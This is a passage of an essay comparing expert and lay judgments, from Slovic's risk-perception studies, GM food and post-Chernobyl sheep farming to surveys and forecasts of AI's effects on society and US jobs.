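Sapienza and Zingales attribute the gap to different assumptions by economists and the public. Economists who prefer a carbon tax usually assume that the government will return the revenue fairly. The researchers asked people who preferred fuel-economy rules whether they would switch to the tax if the government promised to offset it by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% said they would. Of those who refused, 51% did not trust the government to keep the promise and 14% did not trust experts. The public also recognized that the rules had a cost, since 70% expected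 them to raise car prices.

The economists also took questions more literally. Of the economists, 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus package had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, 46% agreed with the first claim and 43% with the second. The public seems to have interpreted both questions as asking whether the package was worth the money.

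When experts and the public make different assumptions, they are answering different questions, so their disagreement doesn't show that the public is wrong, regardless of who knows more. A carbon tax, for example, may be worthwhile with a rebate but not without one. Similarly, an AI expert who expects AI to benefit the country may be assuming that its gains will reach most people. A pollster could check this by asking both groups what they would expect if the gains were widely shared and what they would expect if they weren't.

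### A first step with Pew's figures

Pew's published percentages allow a small version of Caplan's calculation for the 39-point gap on whether AI will have a positive effect on the country. McClain and colleagues found positive expectations among 56% of all experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women, which implies that about 74% of the experts were men. If the experts had been half men and half women, roughly like the public, their figure would have been:

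0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 36 = 49.5%

If the experts had the public's mix of men and women, their gap with the public's 17% would be 32.5 points instead of 39, so the sex ratio accounts for a sixth of the gap. This is an informed-public estimate that controls only for sex.

Adjusting the public instead gives a smaller answer. With the experts' sex ratio, the public's figure (22% for men and 12% for women) would be:

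0.74 × 22 + 0.26 × 12 = 19.4%

That closes the gap by only 2.4 points. The two results differ because men and women are 27 points apart among experts and 10 points apart among the public. In his regressions, Caplan assumed that each trait had the same effect in both groups. That assumption would be a mistake for AI, so a full test would have to let the effect of sex, and probably of other traits, differ between experts and the public.

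The remaining 32.5 points do not measure public error. Experts and the public also differ in income, employer and much else, and no outcome could prove either group's answer to Pew's question wrong. Caplan's method would work better on a forecast, such as when AI will be able to do a certain task, because researchers could later check whether the informed public's forecast was closer than the actual public's.

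A full test would need each person's answers, and both groups would have to be asked the same background questions. These should cover income, party, ideology and job security, as they did in 1996. For AI, they should also cover whether people work for an AI company or own shares in one, how much they use AI, and how far they trust the companies and the government. Both groups should take the same quiz about AI, because otherwise the researchers would again be treating membership of a profession as if it were knowledge.

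Pew's expert sample is rather limited for this purpose. McClain and colleagues had too few Black or Hispanic experts, and too few who worked in government, at nonprofits or for themselves, to report these groups' views separately. Of the 8,377 people on the list of possible experts, 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12% (Pew Research Center, 2025). The first invitations brought in very few responses, so Pew rewrote them to emphasize the topic more and added a $25 gift card. An invitation that stresses AI may attract people who are keen on it or worried about it.

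McClain and colleagues did not attempt this kind of test. Even with perfect controls, surveying each group once would leave the same selection problem as in Caplan's analysis, because people who are hopeful about AI may be more likely to study it.

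## When the public and specialists mean different things by risk

Caplan's test assumes that economists and the public are answering the same question. This is doubtful for dangerous technologies, because "how risky is it?" can be about the number of deaths or many other things. In the late 1970s, psychologists began to study this difference with the psychometric approach, in which they ask people to rate hazards numerically and then look for what best predicts the ratings.

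### Ranking thirty hazards

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes the best-known of these studies. The respondents were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a club for business and professional people, and 15 experts in risk assessment. Each person ranked 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky. They then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others against it, so 200 meant 20 times as risky. The table shows where four of the hazards ranked, with 1 as the riskiest.

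| Hazard | League | Students | Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The lay groups worried more than the experts about nuclear power but less about X-rays, though both involve radiation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) reports that experts also take radon, a natural radioactive gas, more seriously than the public does.

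Slovic and colleagues then compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92. The lay groups' correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

Rating by deaths is normal practice among risk analysts. As *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* explains, they usually define risk as an expected value: the deaths in each possible accident, multiplied by its probability and added up. With a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills one person, the risk is:

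0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths

On this definition, a rare catastrophe adds little to the risk. The same paper quotes a 1985 estimate that the worst meltdown that analysts normally consider would kill 50,000 people and has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening at a given reactor in a given year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, only about 2% of the average harm from reactor accidents.

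To find out what lay people had in mind, Slovic and colleagues had all four groups rate the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the danger by choice and whether it could kill many at once. Several of these tended to go together, so factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many ratings, reduced the nine to two. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, frightening and likely to be fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale, while X-rays seemed more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded.

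The experts described the hazards in much the same way and also saw nuclear power as dreadful and hard to control. But their risk ratings were unrelated to these characteristics. Slovic and colleagues could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the respondents' own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years.

### Other values or wrong numbers

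Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987) argues that the public has a broader idea of risk than experts do, because lay people count things that death tolls omit, such as whether those exposed have any control, whether the danger falls fairly and whether it could become a catastrophe. Slovic considered these concerns legitimate. If he is right, a member of the League of Women Voters who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk and an expert who ranked it twentieth could agree on every probability.

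Their estimates of deaths in an average year support this. The League members and students typically expected nuclear power to kill between 20 and 30 Americans, fewer than any other hazard on the list and fewer than the technical estimate of about 100. A belief that it was killing a lot of people can't be why they ranked it first.

Respondents' guesses about bad years support the opposite reading, that the public gets the probabilities and quantities wrong. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review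 of Slovic's work, that people often ignore probability when an outcome frightens them.

The official study was an imperfect standard of comparison. Its count of prompt deaths leaves out later cancers, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, killed about 30 people within months, and in 2005 a forum of UN agencies projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. One accident cannot establish the worst case, but 100,000 deaths looks much too high.

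So both readings are partly right about the same respondents. We can tell them apart only because Slovic and colleagues asked separately about risk, deaths and disasters. If they had asked only "how risky is nuclear power?", we could not have distinguished a difference in values from a mistake about numbers.

### Do experts judge risk differently?

Experts are said to judge risk by counting deaths and the public by feelings of dread, but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than its fame suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, evaluated the nine studies that compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently from the public, or more accurately. None of the studies matched the groups on traits such as age, sex and education, which are related to how people rate risks. If the experts were mostly well-educated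 men, any differences in their ratings may have come from their sex and education rather than their expertise.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, knew of only one earlier study that had compared the accuracy of expert and lay judgments of risk. In that study, a mixed group of 15 experts came closer than lay people to the true annual numbers of deaths. Wright and colleagues ran a larger test with insurance underwriters and university students. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups overestimated the dangers, though both ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well. Wright and colleagues questioned the common-sense assumption that professional risk assessors are better at judging how large a risk is.

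Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, dealt with the matching problem by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and flying school, though the experienced pilots were about 11 years older. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots rated five of them clearly lower, including electrical failures (30 against the trainees' 50) and bird strikes (30 against 46), and their ratings fitted the true frequencies better.

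These pilots had learned under good conditions. After every accident, a committee investigates and sends its report to all units, and the pilots discuss it. Thomson and colleagues draw on a framework by Bolger and Wright, who argue that experts judge well when the task resembles their daily work and they get usable feedback on it. Without either, there is no reason to expect them to do better than a beginner. An AI researcher gets feedback within days on whether a model has learned to do a task, but very little on whether AI will damage elections or friendships. Even for the pilots, experience may have had a drawback, since those with more flying hours chose riskier options in hypothetical scenarios, which Thomson and colleagues suspect was due to overconfidence.

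Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that experts perceive risks much as the public does, at a similar level and for similar reasons, except that they rate the risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller. They may know those risks better or have an interest in thinking them small. Sjöberg also reports that dread and novelty explain little of how people perceive risk. This is compatible with Slovic's near-perfect predictions, which were of a group's average rating of each hazard. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, which is much harder to predict.

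Experts also disagree with one another. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found large differences between toxicologists and lay people, but also between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. They concluded that the limits of the science may be at least as much to blame for disputes about chemicals as public misconceptions. When specialists disagree about the method itself, it is hard to say which public beliefs would be right.

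### Genetically modified food

In some disputes, though, later evidence has shown who was right. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of scientists who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that genetically modified (GM) food is generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of US adults. This was the widest gap in the survey.

The 88% is weaker evidence than it looks because the association has members in every science, including astronomers, who have no special knowledge of GM crops. Also, 67% of the public thought that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of these crops, and counting how many scientists held a view would not have answered that doubt.

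Health data did answer it, at least for large effects. For *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications, including many animal-feeding experiments. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. If GM food caused much cancer, diabetes, kidney disease or allergy, North American rates should have risen relative to European ones after the 1990s, and the committee found no such pattern. Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young (2014) reviewed records covering more than 100 billion farm animals and found no decline in their health after GM feed became common.

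The committee acknowledged that such comparisons can miss a small or slow effect. Still, the scientists were right on the question Pew asked, and most of the public was wrong.

People's objections were not only about safety, however. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans about genetically engineered food and found that 71% of its opponents wanted it prohibited regardless of its risks and benefits. Better information about safety would not resolve that objection, and a survey of scientists could not show that it is mistaken.

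### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which the specialists were wrong. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and officials expected the ban to last three weeks. They assumed the soil would bind the caesium, so sheep would stop eating it and soon excrete what they had already absorbed.

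As Wynne recounts in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), that assumption came from research on clay soils. Much of the Cumbrian upland is acid peat, in which caesium stays available to plants. The grass took it up again, the sheep ate the grass, and the sheep's radiation readings stayed high. The last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012, 26 years after the accident.

The officials also ignored what the farmers knew about their own work. In one trial, scientists spread a caesium-absorbing mineral on plots and fenced sheep on each plot to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the trial. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned it for much the same reasons. The farmers also suspected that some contamination was older and came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught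 fire in 1957. Officials told them that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. According to Wynne, scientists later attributed only about half the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests.

The farmers knew no more than the officials about how caesium behaves in peat, and only repeated measurements of sheep, plants and soil exposed the mistake about this. But the farmers did know about grazing, fences and local history, and the officials treated this knowledge as irrelevant because it didn't come from science.

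Wynne was criticising what sociologists call the deficit model, the habit of explaining public mistrust by a lack of knowledge. Farmers in Cumbria had good reason for their mistrust, because they had watched confident predictions fail. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the same habit in debates about AI. But the criticism can go too far, since many Americans were mistaken about the safety of GM food.

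The two cases would have looked alike to anyone who knew only the two groups' opinions, since in both the specialists were confident and the public was wary. Disease rates supported the specialists in the first case, and radiation readings contradicted them in the second. Nobody has comparable measurements yet for most of AI's effects on society.

### How Germans and AI experts weigh risk and benefit

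Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, applied the psychometric approach to AI. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, such as "improves our health" or "destroys many jobs". Respondents rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be if it came true. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

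| Rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Even the experts' average rating was slightly negative, but many of the 71 statements were unpleasant, so the averages are more informative about the difference between the groups than about AI.

To see how people get from risk and benefit to a verdict, Brauner and colleagues ran a regression for each group:

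overall value = constant + a × benefit − b × risk

Benefit carried about the same weight for the public and the experts. The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

Suppose that an expert and a member of the public agree that a use of AI scores 60 for benefit and 60 for risk. If each point of benefit counts as 1, their verdicts are:

- expert: 60 − 60 ÷ 3 = 40
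- member of the public: 60 − 60 ÷ 2 = 30

A member of the public and a specialist can agree about what AI will do and still judge it differently. If one counts risk half as much as benefit and the other counts it a third as much, neither has made a factual error, because nothing that happens in the next ten years could show which weight is right. Two investors may likewise agree on the odds of a share price falling, though only one is willing to buy.

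The difference in weights is easy to overrate, however. The same arithmetic with the groups' average ratings, ignoring the constants, gives:

- experts: 15.3 − 19.3 ÷ 3 = 8.9
- public: −5.2 − 34.7 ÷ 2 = −22.6
- public, with the experts' weights: −5.2 − 34.7 ÷ 3 = −16.8

Most of the gap between public and expert verdicts on AI comes from how the two groups rate its risks and benefits, rather than how much weight they give each. The public sees more risk and much less benefit. Giving the public the experts' weights closes less than a fifth of the gap, and giving the experts the public's weights closes about a tenth. Some of the difference in ratings could be error, but a rating of "high risk" has no unit, so it can't be checked.

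It isn't clear what respondents meant by risk. The experts gave "destroys humanity" a personal risk of 31, far below the 78 they gave to "is misused by criminals". The end of humanity would be worse for anyone than criminal misuse, so the experts presumably rated it lower because they thought it very unlikely (−76 for likelihood). The public thought it less unlikely (−20) and rated its risk at 42. The experts seem to have multiplied harm by probability, as risk analysts do, but we can't tell from the ratings whether the public did the same.

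Haste may have affected the public's answers too. The public rated the overall value of the destruction of humanity at −43, and the experts rated it at −81. (The preprint's text describes the public as the more negative group, but its results table shows the reverse.) The public's real view is probably more negative than −43. The median member of the public finished the questionnaire in 9.8 minutes, which leaves under eight seconds for each of 75 ratings, and careless answers pull an average towards zero. Brauner and colleagues take the experts' wider spread of ratings as a sign of more nuanced views, but more careful answering would also produce a wider spread.

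Rowe and Wright's old objection applies here too. Men made up 78% of the experts and 48% of the public, and the median age was 36.5 for experts and 51 for the public. Some of the difference in weights may therefore reflect age and sex rather than expertise in AI. Different beliefs about facts may also explain some of it. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make its risks count for less, and an expert who thinks engineers will fix a problem has a factual reason to discount it. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

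The public also tended to see risk and benefit as opposites. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.64 among the public and only −0.30 among the experts, so experts more often thought that AI was both useful and dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in which 41% of AI scientists saw high risks together with high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. People who dislike a technology may rate it poorly on everything, which would be a fault in reasoning. But ignorance is a poor general explanation for worry about AI. Lee and others (2024), cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see greater risks.

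### Which harms come first

The British public and AI researchers worry most about the same harms from AI, which suggests that the public is not worried about the wrong things. O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) gave 4,260 AI researchers the list of possible harms that the UK's Office for National Statistics had used with the British public in 2023. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact between people.

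The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, so small differences between the two groups mean little. O'Donovan and colleagues did find, though, that researchers in Britain did not differ much from the rest. Both groups chose from a list, which makes agreement easier. The researchers' answers varied far more when they named their greatest worry in their own words.

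The groups disagreed much more about benefits. Of the British public, 36% did not think that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of the researchers, and 28% of the public thought that the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. Pew's American figures also show a wide gap on benefits and a narrow one on most harms. A campaign to correct the public's fears would therefore target the beliefs on which the two groups differ least. It would be more useful to ask why so many people expect no benefit. They may not know what AI can do, or they may know but doubt that any of the gains will reach them.

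Some researchers do blame public ignorance. In the open question, 5.4% named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry, a larger share than named existential risk. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. That fits Sjöberg's finding about people who manage a risk, but these researchers may also know more about their own products.

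The apparent difference in values between researchers and the public over training data nearly disappears when "don't know" answers are excluded. Overall, 47% of academic researchers, 43% of industry researchers and 37% of the British public said that creators' explicit permission should be required. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the public's share is 37 ÷ 75, or 49%, about the same as the academics'. Loakman and Lin had found the public far more opposed than practitioners to training without consent, but they used different answer options and a much less representative sample.

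## What the gap on jobs and wages shows

Statisticians count jobs every month, so evidence should settle the disagreement about jobs sooner than most others. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of the public and 25% of AI experts were highly concerned about AI causing job loss. The table gives Pew Research Center's published results from the same surveys on how many in each group expected fewer US jobs over the next 20 years.

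| AI will lead to fewer jobs for | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 39% | 64% |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |

The public was much more pessimistic than the experts about jobs in general, but not about most of these trades. The experts were far more pessimistic about truck drivers, presumably because they expect driverless trucks. Uncertainty among the public explains only part of that gap. Excluding the 21% of the public who were unsure raises the share expecting fewer truck drivers to 42%, still 20 points below the experts' unadjusted figure.

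The gap in the first row must therefore come from different views of occupations other than cashiers and truck drivers, or from different ideas about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones. Only 5% of the public and 19% of the experts expected AI to lead to more jobs overall, but a third of the experts thought it would make little difference.

### What "fewer jobs" can mean

Many occupations can shrink while total employment doesn't. Imagine a country with ten trades of ten workers each. If six trades lose two workers each and the other four gain three each, most trades shrink but the total stays the same:

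100 − (6 × 2) + (4 × 3) = 100

An expert can therefore expect fewer cashiers, journalists and truck drivers without expecting fewer jobs.

Pew's wording also doesn't specify whether "fewer jobs" means fewer than today or fewer than there would have been without AI. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% from 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. For every 1,000 white-collar jobs in 2025, that means 1,020 jobs instead of 1,068. Someone who attributes the difference of 48 jobs to AI could say that AI will lead to fewer jobs, even while expecting 20 more than in 2025.

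Other respondents may have been thinking of their own trade, or of the hard years between losing one job and finding another. A nurse and an economist could give opposite answers to Pew's question even if they expected the same employment figures for the next 20 years.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists often reply to fears that machines will take people's work with the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does leaves less for people. Suppose AI cuts the price of a translation from $100 to $40. Customers may order so many more translations that translators are busier than before. If not, customers save $60 on each translation and can spend it on something else, such as a restaurant meal, which creates work for cooks.

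AI also creates some jobs directly. Data centre construction helped US factories add 101,000 jobs and construction firms add 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut jobs in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). Fears of mass unemployment are also old. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reprints the description of a 1978 BBC television programme about microchips, which predicted the loss of millions of jobs.

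But most worries about job loss don't depend on the fallacy. The translator may not be able to cook, and the restaurant may be in another city. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) of a federal programme for Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened their unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised their total earnings by over $18,000. It could hardly have helped that much if people who lose their jobs moved easily into new ones.

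Even a fear that the total number of jobs will fall can be reasonable. The economists' reply assumes that when people spend the money they save, businesses must hire workers to meet the extra demand. If machines could do that work more cheaply too, spending could grow without more hiring, or people might keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay. This argument doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. It depends on a forecast of how capable and cheap AI will become. Pew did not ask people for their reasons, so we don't know how many of the 64% relied on the fallacy.

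### Which experts to ask

Pew chose its experts for their work on AI, so their 39% is a weak benchmark for total employment. Labour economists are better placed to judge whether a truck driver who loses a job finds other work, and what the freight company does with the money it saves.

Economists don't agree on the answer either. *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, by Bharat Chandar, reports on a survey of 15 economists, all of whom expected AI to raise productivity. Five, including Chandar, expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a net gain. Chandar thinks such questions combine several different ones. US economists in a larger poll in May 2026 were also rather unsure, according to Chicago Booth. In 1996, by contrast, economists rated the displacement of workers by technology as barely a problem.

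In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts the specialists into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities than it removes. Someone who tells the public to listen to the experts would have to say which camp they mean.

Forecasting specialists lean towards the public's answer. In the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast was that total US employment would rise 1% by 2027, then fall 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. A 4% fall would be a serious loss, but it would not come close to ending work.

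A gap can disappear when different experts are surveyed. Murphy and colleagues found that AI experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 10.1%. This doesn't show that the public was right, because the two surveys differed in other ways and LEAP's own economists mostly agreed with its other experts. But a reader who compared the public's forecast only with the one from Karger and colleagues' economists would have had no reason to think the public was wrong.

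### Economic forecasts from five groups

The study by Karger and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued as a working paper, allows the fullest comparison. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed:

- 69 economists
- 27 people from the AI industry
- 25 AI policy professionals
- 38 superforecasters
- 401 members of the public.

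In most of their results, they combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

The survey took eight hours on average. Experts received $100 an hour, while members of the public received $30 or $40 in total, so the public had less reason to spend time on their answers. Karger and colleagues recruited the public through CloudResearch Connect, as LEAP did, and these participants may also like AI more than most Americans do. Only 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers for experience and continent had little effect on the main results.

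Respondents forecast the economy first as they expected it to develop, and then under three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it could do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots could help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

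The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050, with those for the rapid scenario in brackets. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% (3.5%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 2.8% (4.5%) |
| Labour-force participation | 58.3% (55.0%) | 60.0% (54.0%) | 58.2% (54.6%) | 60.0% (57.7%) |
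| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 75.0% (80.0%) | 75.0% (80.0%) | 74.5% (75.0%) | 75.0% (80.0%) |

Growth was about 2.4% a year when the survey began, so no group expected much acceleration unless AI progress was rapid. Economists mainly cited the time firms take to adopt new technology, which was decades for electricity and computers. Even in the rapid scenario, the 3.5% growth they forecast would be below the average of the post-war boom.

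All the groups expected a smaller share of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. To estimate AI's part in this, Karger and colleagues compared economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress:

(59.2% − 55.0%) × 270 million adults ≈ 11 million people

They round this to 10 million lost jobs. The figure is rough because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

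The public was more optimistic than the economists about labor force participation. It also expected rapid AI progress to lower participation the least of the four groups. The median forecast for 2050 is lower in the rapid scenario than overall by 2.3 percentage points for the public, 3.3 for economists, 3.6 for superforecasters and 6 for AI experts. In Pew's survey, however, the public was more pessimistic than the experts about jobs.

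The difference between the two public samples may explain some of this reversal. Karger and colleagues also showed respondents historical data, which may have kept the forecasts of people who knew little about the subject close to the current rate. Labor force participation also doesn't fall when someone loses a good job and takes a bad one, or is still looking for work, though that person might well tell Pew that AI means fewer jobs. Whatever the reason for the reversal, Pew's result shows that a larger share of the public than of experts expects job losses, which doesn't mean the public expects larger losses.

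Assuming rapid progress, the AI experts also expected higher unemployment in 2050 than the economists did, at 8% rather than 6%. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. The economists' combined forecasts gave about a 14% chance that labor force participation in 2050 would be below 45% under rapid AI progress, and a 10% chance that it would be above about 65%. Karger and colleagues calculated that the economists' long-run disagreement came mostly from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how capable AI would become. If so, teaching the public more about AI would not bring its forecasts to a single expert answer, because the economists themselves disagree about the economic effects.

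### Care work and job guarantees

The public did disagree with the economists about care and service work, which makes up about 46% of the US labour force. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected this share to rise to 57.1% by 2050, while the public expected it to fall to 42%. No other group expected a fall. This fits Pew's finding that the public worries more than AI experts do about the jobs of teachers and doctors.

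The occupations that economists most often expected to grow depend on physical presence and human contact, which are difficult to automate. That is a good reason to expect growth in the near future. But in the rapid scenario, robots can help in any home, so the public may have based its answers on the scenario as described. Future employment figures could show who was closer, but only if AI progress turns out to be rapid.

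The largest gap was over policy, with 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists supporting a programme that would guarantee a federally funded job to any adult who wants one. The public was also more supportive of a universal basic income of $1,000 a month (47.9% against 37.4% of economists). Both groups largely supported retraining for displaced workers.

The economists opposed the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise labor force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. They must have objected to something else, such as its cost or side effects. A member of the public could agree with their forecast for participation and still support the guarantee, so the gap on this policy doesn't show that the public is mistaken about jobs.

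### Total employment so far

Anyone who thinks AI has already destroyed a large share of American jobs is wrong. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but had added an average of 70,000 a month over the year.

The unemployment rate alone is not very reassuring, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In November, 178,000 people left the workforce. The Los Angeles Times attributes the shortage of workers to retirements and the government's crackdown on immigration. AI could still have pushed some people out, which is why Karger and colleagues prefer to measure the labor force participation rate.

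Payroll records support the same conclusion about total employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a group of US firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that AI could do or speed up. An earlier analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

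The evidence on total jobs does not yet favour either the public or the experts, because Pew's survey asked about the 20 years to 2044. Someone who expects heavy job losses in the 2030s could have predicted the figures so far, and so could someone who expects none.

### Young workers and particular trades

The total can hide losses among particular groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of 89:

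89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, or 19% lower

Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers, which had been 15% in July 2025, came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in work that people use AI to automate rather than to assist with.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues. But the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find it when they leave out technology firms.

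*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides better evidence of cause. It covers 5,414 firms that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing software code, and could buy its AI assistant, Copilot. Large firms find it easier to buy a new product when their contract with the seller is due for review, and GitHub had scheduled these reviews before Copilot existed. Some firms therefore adopted Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

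A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers each month. Since the review led only some firms to adopt Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut their technical hiring by 29%, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Firms did not hire fewer accountants, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

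The firms that adopted Copilot did not dismiss more people, and their total technical staff did not shrink in the first year. The people they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere, but a study of individual firms can't show whether they did. Hiring also slowed at firms that never adopted Copilot. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to a wider slump in these occupations.

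Danish evidence is less clear about AI's role. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but Karger and colleagues note that an earlier version of this research did not find a strong link between the decline and firms' use of AI. The Danish result doesn't contradict the Copilot study, because an average for all workers could easily miss a loss confined to junior programmers.

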